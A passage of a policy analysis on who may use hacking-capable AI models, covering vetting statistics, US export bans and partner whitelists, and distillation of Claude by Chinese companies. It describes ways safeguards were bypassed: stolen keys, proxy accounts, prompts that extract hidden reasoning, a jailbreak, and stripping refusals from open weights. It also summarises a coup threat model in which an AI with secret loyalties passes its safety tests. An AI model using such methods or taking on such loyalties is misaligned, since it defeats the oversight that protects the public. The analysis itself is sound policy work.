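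The rules for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, are stricter still. OpenAI introduced it on 5 November and also rates it as Critical. In one of the company's tests it exploited 48.5 per cent of the flaws, against 32.1 per cent for its predecessor. It also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. An organisation needs separate approval to use it and has to register the internet addresses it will send requests from. Someone who steals the organisation's access key therefore cannot simply use it from home, as the activist behind GTG-50029 might have done with the keys he took.

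OpenAI's approach has moved much closer to Anthropic's since April. OpenAI still admits individuals to Blue through an objective, partly automated check, but it selects the organisations that can use its most dangerous models. This was probably unavoidable, because a photo of a driving licence shows who someone is but is weak grounds for giving them a tool that can break into well-protected systems.

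### How many bad users a check lets through

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1 per cent of them, or 100, intend to misuse the model. The check stops 90 per cent of the ill-intentioned applicants but also rejects 5 per cent of the honest ones. The numbers of bad users who get in and honest ones who do not are

$$100\times0.1=10\qquad\text{and}\qquad 9{,}900\times0.05=495.$$

The check reduced the share of bad users from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 members. But 495 of the 585 people it rejected (85 per cent) were honest, so a rejection, like the warning signs in biology, does not prove bad intent.

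If 100 of 10,000 applicants were bad, a stricter check that stopped 99 per cent of them and rejected 20 per cent of honest applicants would let in one bad user and turn away 1,980 honest people. That trade-off could be sensible for GPT-6 Cyber and excessive for a model that only reviews code.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that each person applies only once. If the 90 rejected bad applicants reapplied with borrowed identities, and the check worked as well as before, another nine would get in. The easier it is to get a second identity, the less effective the check is. People already trade accounts on survey sites, and access to a hacking model would be worth much more.

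Ten bad users can also do serious damage. The lone activist in Anthropic's report got into at least 14 organisations using weaker models than those OpenAI now restricts.

### Watching members after they join

OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It also monitors members' activity and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

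Monitoring is necessary partly because, as in biology, checking someone's identity does little to establish their intent. An employee of a real security company can also work for a spy agency or decide to rob a client. Members who were honest when they joined may later decide to misuse their access or lend someone their account.

Admission checks do make monitoring more manageable. In the example above, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest members would flag about 94 of them, plus any of the ten bad users it caught. Investigators could review each one by hand. With millions of anonymous users, the same error rate would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

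Permission is hard to monitor because companies hire testers to attack their systems, and a tester's request looks much like a criminal's. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for an attack on a live website. The model with ordinary trusted access offers a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack. OpenAI's rules forbid members from attacking systems without authorisation, but the software cannot determine from those rules who owns a website. Members could register the systems they are allowed to test, and OpenAI could confirm this with the owners and block attacks on anything else.

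The provider also needs to see how its models are used. OpenAI warned in April that it might have less visibility into users who reach its models through other companies' platforms. In August it began offering both tiers through Amazon's cloud (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). OpenAI still approves each customer, but it now relies on Amazon to protect part of the route customers use to reach the models.

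Verification also lets OpenAI give the police a name if a verified member breaks into a company, a benefit not reflected in these numbers. OpenAI can't do this for someone using a stolen key. The risk of being identified may deter people who live where the police would act, but it will do little to deter a foreign spy whose own government supplied the identity document.

### Privacy

An applicant has to trust a private company with a copy of their identity document. If the copy leaks, they can replace the document but not their face or date of birth. Criminals and intelligence services would want a list of security researchers, and someone who investigates government spyware may have good reasons not to be on it.

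OpenAI can reply that the identity check is voluntary, since people who refuse it can still use ChatGPT with standard safeguards. That is fair for most users, but less so for a security researcher whose competitors have all accepted the check. Anonymous credentials, like those proposed for public consultations, would protect privacy better, but they would also remove the name that makes a member accountable. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the identities and reveal one only on a court's order.

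The companies also want to see what members do with the models, while security firms want to keep their clients' weaknesses secret. Customers can expect less privacy with more dangerous models. For example, customers whose agreements bar OpenAI from retaining their data must set up a separate safety system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Researchers whom the schemes leave out

Many important programs depend on volunteers who have no security budget. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting the model gives defenders valuable time, but objects that independent open-source maintainers will have to deal with automated discovery tools without access to the best ones. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so a maintainer without a company usually cannot use the models that large firms do.

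Both companies have tried to mitigate this. The Linux Foundation is a Glasswing partner, and by April OpenAI had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, which helps even maintainers who never get direct access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, but these help only people OpenAI has already approved. Somebody still has to fix what the models find, and Fernholz reports that many defenders feel they have received more work than they can handle.

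Foreign researchers can be worse off because Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI says it cannot approve people whom its identity requirements rule out. Some restriction by country makes sense if a government could force a researcher to hand over access. But location is a poor guide to intent, as the biology cases showed. Hospitals in an excluded country also run much of the same software as hospitals elsewhere, and their defenders have to wait for foreigners to find the flaws and publish updates.

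Someone whom OpenAI wrongly rejects has little recourse, because its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In 2026 the company removed access from some individual Blue members after a technical error in its verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of success. An appeal to a person who could examine the evidence would cost little compared with the credits, and would help many of the 495 honest applicants in the example.

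Even members complain of refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Justicz told TechCrunch that OpenAI seemed to have weakened Blue since he used it. Meanwhile, attackers can download open-weight models and strip out the safeguards. That argues strongly against blocking routine defensive work, but it supports opening the most powerful models to everyone only if open-weight models are just as good.

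### What members gain over their competitors

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access to Mythos Preview let them learn what it could do before their rivals did. A small security company that could not join might lose customers to one that could, even if the small company had better staff. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners.

Some of this advantage is hard to avoid when the aim is to protect widely used software, because the companies that make it are often the largest. Anthropic reduced the problem when it added about 150 organisations in June. The vendors' customers also benefit from safer products.

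The AI companies have a commercial interest too. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. A customer that builds its work around GPT-6 Cyber will find it expensive to leave. OpenAI says that a purchase alone cannot guarantee access. But OpenAI both sells the product and decides who is trustworthy enough to buy it, and a rejected company has no way to tell whether it was turned down for safety or business reasons.

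Publishing the members' names and the reasons for admitting them would let competitors and regulators question those decisions. OpenAI has named some participants, including the security firms SpecterOps and Zscaler, and has let British and American government institutes test GPT-5.4-Cyber. There may be good security reasons for keeping other names private, since attackers would like to know whose employees have access to the strongest models. In that case, a government auditor could see the full list and check whether the company had applied the same standard to everyone.

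## The US government decides who may use frontier models

In June 2026 the US government began to take part in choosing who could use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices alone. The government first offered to cooperate, and within two weeks had used export law to force a product off the market.

### From voluntary review to an export ban

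President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a way for AI developers to submit their strongest models for review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

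The order puts the government ahead of even the first outside customers, though news reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing mandatory restrictions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, only days after launching them. According to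 Anthropic's statement in MLex (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 administration-approved customers, whom it did not name, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* in the Los Angeles Times.

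Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that Anthropic had agreed to guardrails against abuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. Fable 5 returned gradually. Mythos 5 went only to American organisations at first, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before readmitting its other Glasswing partners. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 9 July, after a Commerce Department centre evaluated Sol.

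### The trusted partner list

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find and fix software flaws. A senior official told reporters that it would stop people from wasting effort on the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

Three days later CNBC reported that the programme would go further. Citing CNBC's two unnamed sources, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their restricted programmes. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's Greek-language account, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα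 χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

The official may have described the formal position correctly. OpenAI limited Sol "at their request", and nobody has produced an order compelling it to. But a company that gets such a request two weeks after the same government shut down a competitor's product has good reason to agree. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of similar treatment can't be the whole explanation.

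The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the review framework on time and would not publish it. An official argued in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could.

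In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the whitelist as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Companies that wanted to join had no published rules to consult. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the government for still having no explicit public criteria for trusted partners.

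The administration has since turned its attention to a voluntary accord, which six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and review by the companies' boards. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord concerns how companies supervise their models and doesn't settle which customers may use them, so the June order remains the public basis for the trusted partner scheme.

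### What the law allows

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Review before release, Gold Eagle and the August framework | Executive Order 14409, which does not authorise a mandatory licence |
| Ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Commerce Department's export regulations |
| Exemption on 26 June and withdrawal on 30 June | Further Commerce letters changing that ban |
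| Limit of about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol | A government request, with no known legal order |
| White House approval of the companies' partners, if it happens | The June order provides only for joint selection with developers who volunteer |
| September accord | A voluntary promise with no formal means of enforcement |

The ban has the weakest legal basis. Export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce applied this idea to people who type a question into a model and read the answer. They never receive the model's weights or code, so it is unclear what Anthropic has exported to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software over the internet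 is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is unlikely to succeed. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's original code from its machine-readable version, yet the rule on foreigners in the United States exempts the machine-readable version. Another difficulty is that the letter covered every foreigner in the world, while the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

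Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the ban. The government withdrew the ban a week later, so a court might dismiss the case as moot, although American courts sometimes hear disputes that are likely to recur. If the court dismisses the case, the government will have kept a commercial product offline worldwide for 18 days without a judge ruling on whether it had the legal authority to do so.

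### The reasons for and against

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the administration's aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. There is a serious case for involving the government. British tests of Mythos Preview had already shown that such a model could take over a poorly defended network. A government knows more than any company about which foreign services are trying to get hold of one, and it doesn't lose revenue when it turns a customer away.

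Security experts objected that the Fable ban had no factual basis. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, said almost nobody in his industry believed it had one. He had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. But Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis to the government's finding about foreign military intelligence.

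These views are compatible, since a model can be dangerous in general even if one particular way around its safeguards gives an attacker little they couldn't get elsewhere. Stamos's point is more relevant because the bypass prompted the ban. The government may have had secret evidence, but it did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over "a narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around the safeguards) would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably right, because people keep finding ways around every developer's safeguards. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

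OpenAI agreed to the limits on Sol but did not want them to become "the long-term default", saying that they kept the best tools from developers, security workers and foreign partners who needed them. By September OpenAI was itself restricting the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group, so it can't have objected to all limits on access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports a broader objection from David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI. He warned that restricting access would abandon the pro-innovation strategy that was supposed to win the United States the AI race.

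Another objection concerns civil liberties. People use these models to write, do research and prepare arguments, so deciding who gets the best ones gives a few officials and executives control over a powerful means of expression. If they decide in secret, nobody else can check whether they favour their friends. Legion makes a related claim in its lawsuit, that the models are "informational materials", which some federal laws protect from trade restrictions.

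The objection is much stronger for Fable 5, a general product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, than for a tool that people want mainly for breaking into computers. People who lost Fable 5 could still write with other models. No public evidence shows that the government refused anyone access because of their opinions, but applicants would have no way to check.

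### What a refused applicant can do

If a regional hospital group asks for early access to a new model to find flaws in its own systems and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the developer or the government turned it down. OpenAI says it limited Sol because officials asked it to, while the White House says companies make the decisions. Each can refer complaints to the other, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. Within the government, too, Axios reports that various officials will carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge.

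The hospital could not show that it met the criteria either, because it doesn't know them. Under the order, partners should help to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, a purpose that thousands of organisations could claim to serve. The order doesn't provide for an appeal, and its final section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The framework might include a complaints procedure, but only the participating technology companies can see the framework, according to the AI Now Institute.

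The NSA director also has unreviewed authority over models. He sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch his mistakes. Congress could question him, and voters can punish the president, but both need information first. In June they got some from Bloomberg, which published Lutnick's secret letter to Anthropic four days after he sent it.

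Some secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers assess and improve their own systems. That risk justifies hiding the test, but not the rules for choosing partners, the time allowed for a decision or the name of the official responsible, none of which would help anyone break into a computer. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

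### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

An unfair refusal harms the applicant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, warns instead about the harm that people with access could do to everyone else. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. The report is about systems much more capable than those of 2026.

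People who seize power illegally need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. AI systems that did this work and obeyed only the leader would remove this check. The Malian surveillance system needed only one willing builder, but it still depends on officers to make arrests. A leader will need many people to cooperate until machines can do most of the physical work of soldiers and police.

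Davidson and his co-authors also expect AI to surpass people at the skills that help in a struggle for power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading and hacking. The evidence from 2026 suggests they are right about hacking. The evidence on persuasion is more mixed, because AI has done much better in experiments than in real influence operations. There is little evidence on strategy, and a brilliant plan may not help a ruler whom the army and the public regard as illegitimate.

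Next, a few people must have these abilities while their opponents do not. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research, so that the leading developer pulls further ahead, or if senior officials keep the best systems for themselves. This premise fits 2026 least well, because several companies compete at the frontier and OpenAI put a model with hacking scores close to those of Mythos Preview on general sale within weeks. However, the public sees only what companies release, so the gap between the best internal model and the best public one could widen without anyone outside knowing.

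Finally, the group must succeed before anyone stops it. An AI company's executives, or officials supervising a government project, might be able to switch off a model's refusals and the monitoring of their own use. Davidson and his co-authors also describe secret loyalties, in which someone builds a system that passes its safety tests but serves that person when it matters. Many employees would have to miss the warning signs or keep quiet about them, which is a good reason to doubt that the group would succeed while these projects employ thousands of people. That reason weakens as AI takes over more of the staff's work.

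All of these conditions have to hold at once, and someone in the right position has to want to try, so the argument shows that the outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Thirty days' early access to a model like Mythos 5 would not be enough to overthrow a government. The argument still matters for access policy because a list of approved users directly affects whether powerful abilities stay limited to a few people. A government that restricts a model to protect hospitals from hackers also reduces the number of people who could use a similar model to defend themselves against the government.

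### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI supplier could try to prevent misuse by a state by limiting what the state does with its models. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, but its talks with the Pentagon over the use of Claude in classified settings broke down, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic had ethical and safety concerns about its use in war.

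The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Other AI companies signed new agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in late June the case was still in the federal courts.

But after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, agencies across the government sought access to it while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain label.

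Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, and the refusal exposed it to retaliation. Its bargaining power came mostly from having a model that agencies could not easily replace. Only a law that binds the state itself, and that courts or a legislature can enforce, can set limits that the state cannot escape by changing suppliers.

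### Ways to make the gatekeeper answer

Widening access to frontier models gives more people the means to do harm, but restricting it gives the few who have access more power over everyone else. No rule for choosing users removes this trade-off, though good rules can make restricted access less arbitrary and the people who control it easier to question.

Publishing criteria would be the easiest improvement. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, working with the security agencies, define trusted partners by their function. A company that runs a power grid, for example, could then point to the rule that covers it. Some applicants would tailor their applications to fit, but it would be hard to claim falsely to run a power grid. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could similarly publish the technical features of models that lead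 to export controls, so that developers learn the threshold before they get a letter. But criteria achieve little if officials can ignore them without consequences.

That requires someone independent to review the decisions. The Federation recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for testing models. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they depend for money on government sponsors, including the Pentagon, rather than on AI developers. They would therefore be better at resisting pressure from OpenAI than from the administration. A refused applicant would need a different body, perhaps a panel of judges with security clearances, that could read the secret evidence and order the agency to reconsider.

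Such a body should also examine how the government uses the models. According to Axios, officials must keep detailed logs of who opens a model during the 30-day review. An independent inspector could use the logs to check that people were testing the model and not using it for their own operations. The logs will do less to protect the public than to protect the developer's secrets if only the reviewing agencies can read them.

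Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful systems among several parties, so that no single group has them alone. Several gatekeepers would also help applicants, since a company that one of them wrongly refuses could go to another. The cost is that a dishonest applicant gets more chances too. Take three gatekeepers who decide independently, each wrongly refusing 20 per cent of honest applicants and wrongly admitting 10 per cent of dishonest ones. If any one of them can grant access, the chances that an honest applicant fails everywhere and that a dishonest one succeeds somewhere are

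$$0.2^3=0.8\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.9^3\approx27\%.$$

Under the arrangement that CNBC described, by contrast, a customer would need approval from both the developer and the government. With the same invented error rates, only 1 per cent of dishonest applicants would pass both checks, but 36 per cent of honest ones would fail at least one. Requiring both approvals may be justified for the few models that can break into well-protected systems, provided that applicants who are wrongly refused can appeal. Competing gatekeepers make more sense for models that mostly help people to write and review code, but they have to be independent of one another. If three companies all need the White House's permission to admit a customer, a refusal by the White House shuts that customer out of all three.

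## Copied outputs and open-weight models

Governments and AI companies can decide who uses a model only while it runs on machines they control. They lose control of its abilities if a competitor trains a similar model on its answers (distillation) or if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The two often occur together. Several of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude also publish the weights of their own models.

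### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had caught seven Chinese companies using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. It attributed the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who it said made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and Claude's reply.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it did |
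|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
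| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The totals cover different lengths of time. Per day, DeepSeek's traffic was more than half of Alibaba's average.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through proxy services, middlemen who open accounts with false identities and stolen cards or use access keys stolen from real customers. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly one request per account every 100 seconds. Alibaba used more accounts than that overall. Anthropic counts nearly 5,000 in just one of the two main pools Alibaba used, so the full 151 million exchanges average less than the 43,000 or so per account that 3,500 accounts would imply.

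Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but Claude was answering them. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, and from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Checking the account holder's identity would not have revealed any of these people.

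### How answers become training data

A developer who wants to distil a model collects difficult prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher"), and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model (the "student") to reproduce them. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the successive word fragments of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

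$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next fragment. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same thing.

The teacher model's reasoning is the most valuable material to copy, because the answer to a hard problem alone teaches the student model little about how to solve the next one. Anthropic tries to hide Claude's raw reasoning, and the companies tried many ways of making Claude write it out. A teacher model can also grade the student's work, and Zhipu had Claude do this for its models and write practice tasks with solutions. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

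Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost every task, but Anthropic gives no figures.

However, Khaleej Times notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that copied outputs mostly help with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. A new flagship model also needs a huge initial training run. When British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it was far behind the leading American models at developing attacks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation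 may be part of the reason.

A student model can't copy answers that the teacher model refuses to give. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Refusals therefore give some protection against copying, but a determined company will look for the least protected model that is good enough.

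Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. This is certainly true of filters, monitoring and bans, which are separate from the model. A distilled model could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals. Developers can train the distilled model to refuse harmful requests afterwards, with varying success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It also found signs that GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese models did.

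### Catching the copiers

Anthropic looks for irregular activity and account details that point to a proxy network, and uses classifiers to recognise requests designed to extract Claude's reasoning. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of misuse, since a legitimate software company may also run Claude all day. When other signs suggest that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, Anthropic can demand proof of identity.

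Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it acts, because single bans achieve little. Even after it banned all of Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which must make it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

Anthropic also tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and Fable 5.1 stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning. Neither measure helps with transcripts already being sold. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need fraudulent accounts.

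Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to organisations it has chosen. This supports vetted access for reasons largely unrelated to hackers, since a company without an account can't easily collect millions of the model's answers.

### Theft or ordinary practice

In a June letter to American officials about the same activity, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had no comment at the time, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* (Eastland, Bloomberg), and does not appear to have answered the September figures either. The September total is five times the June figure, yet Anthropic describes far fewer accounts. The campaign may have grown and changed its methods, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

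Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, VOA reports. OpenAI, which has its own records, linked part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that training on American models' outputs had become mainstream in Chinese industry. The finding supports Anthropic's general claim but doesn't show who used fake accounts.

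Nobody outside these companies can say how much the copying helped. Anthropic's count of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved another model. A proper test would compare one of the Qwen models with a version trained without Claude's answers, which only Alibaba could build.

The Chinese response is that distillation is normal. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Khaleej Times reports that Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department they might act against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. It also notes that distillation is not illegal.

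Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when the teacher model's owner permits it. Its position is awkward because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. One of the cases covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic says the training was fair use. If it was, it is hard to see why training on Claude's answers should be theft in itself.

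But that argument doesn't excuse using stolen cards and keys, which harms people outside the dispute, or sending customers' private data to another company without telling them. If Anthropic's account is right, "fraud" describes the wrongdoing better than "theft" does.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not put any company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. A House bill against copying American models had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to adopt it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

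The US government has moved faster on computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. These restrictions could delay Chinese models more than a ban on copying would. According to VOA, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing.

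### Why nobody can recall a download

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can't see what the person asks, close an account or add a filter after discovering a problem. It can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work, and their owners can share them. Companies that host open models can monitor their customers, but a customer can avoid this by running the model privately. Mali's intelligence service could keep using its surveillance platform in this way after Anthropic banned the consultant.

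Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so they remain when someone downloads the model, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them to remove the refusals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro did not get as far in each one.

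A provider can try to find the one dangerous person among a million account holders, but someone who publishes a model's weights doesn't know who has them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a general index. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025.

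The lag for a single model can differ from this average. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty range for Kimi's score is 148 to 159, so the exact lag of any one model is hard to determine.

In July AISI reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. It gave models 70 separate tasks, from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for experts, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

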